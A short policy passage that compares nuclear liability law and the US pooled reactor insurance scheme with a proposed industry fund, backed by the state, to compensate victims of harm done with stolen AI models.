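Nuclear power has the most developed liability scheme. In many countries, the law makes the plant's operator responsible for an accident even if a supplier caused it, so victims don't have to work out whose part failed. In the United States, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If that runs out, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide how to handle any further losses.

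A similar rule for AI would let the hospital claim from the developer even if the thieves had come in through a supplier's update, and the developer could then recover from the supplier whatever their contract allowed. But radiation spreads from a known site, while a stolen model can do harm anywhere, and its victims may not be able to tell where it came from. A common fund would partly solve this, because the hospital would have to show only that the gang had used a model stolen from one of the contributing companies, though even that would sometimes be impossible to prove.

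The fund would also be small. If six leading companies each promised $2 billion, it would hold $12 billion, less than a quarter of the $50 billion loss in the earlier example. The state would have to cover much of the rest or leave victims unpaid. It should charge the companies an annual fee for that protection, and charge more to those that do badly in audits, so that careful companies don't pay for careless ones.
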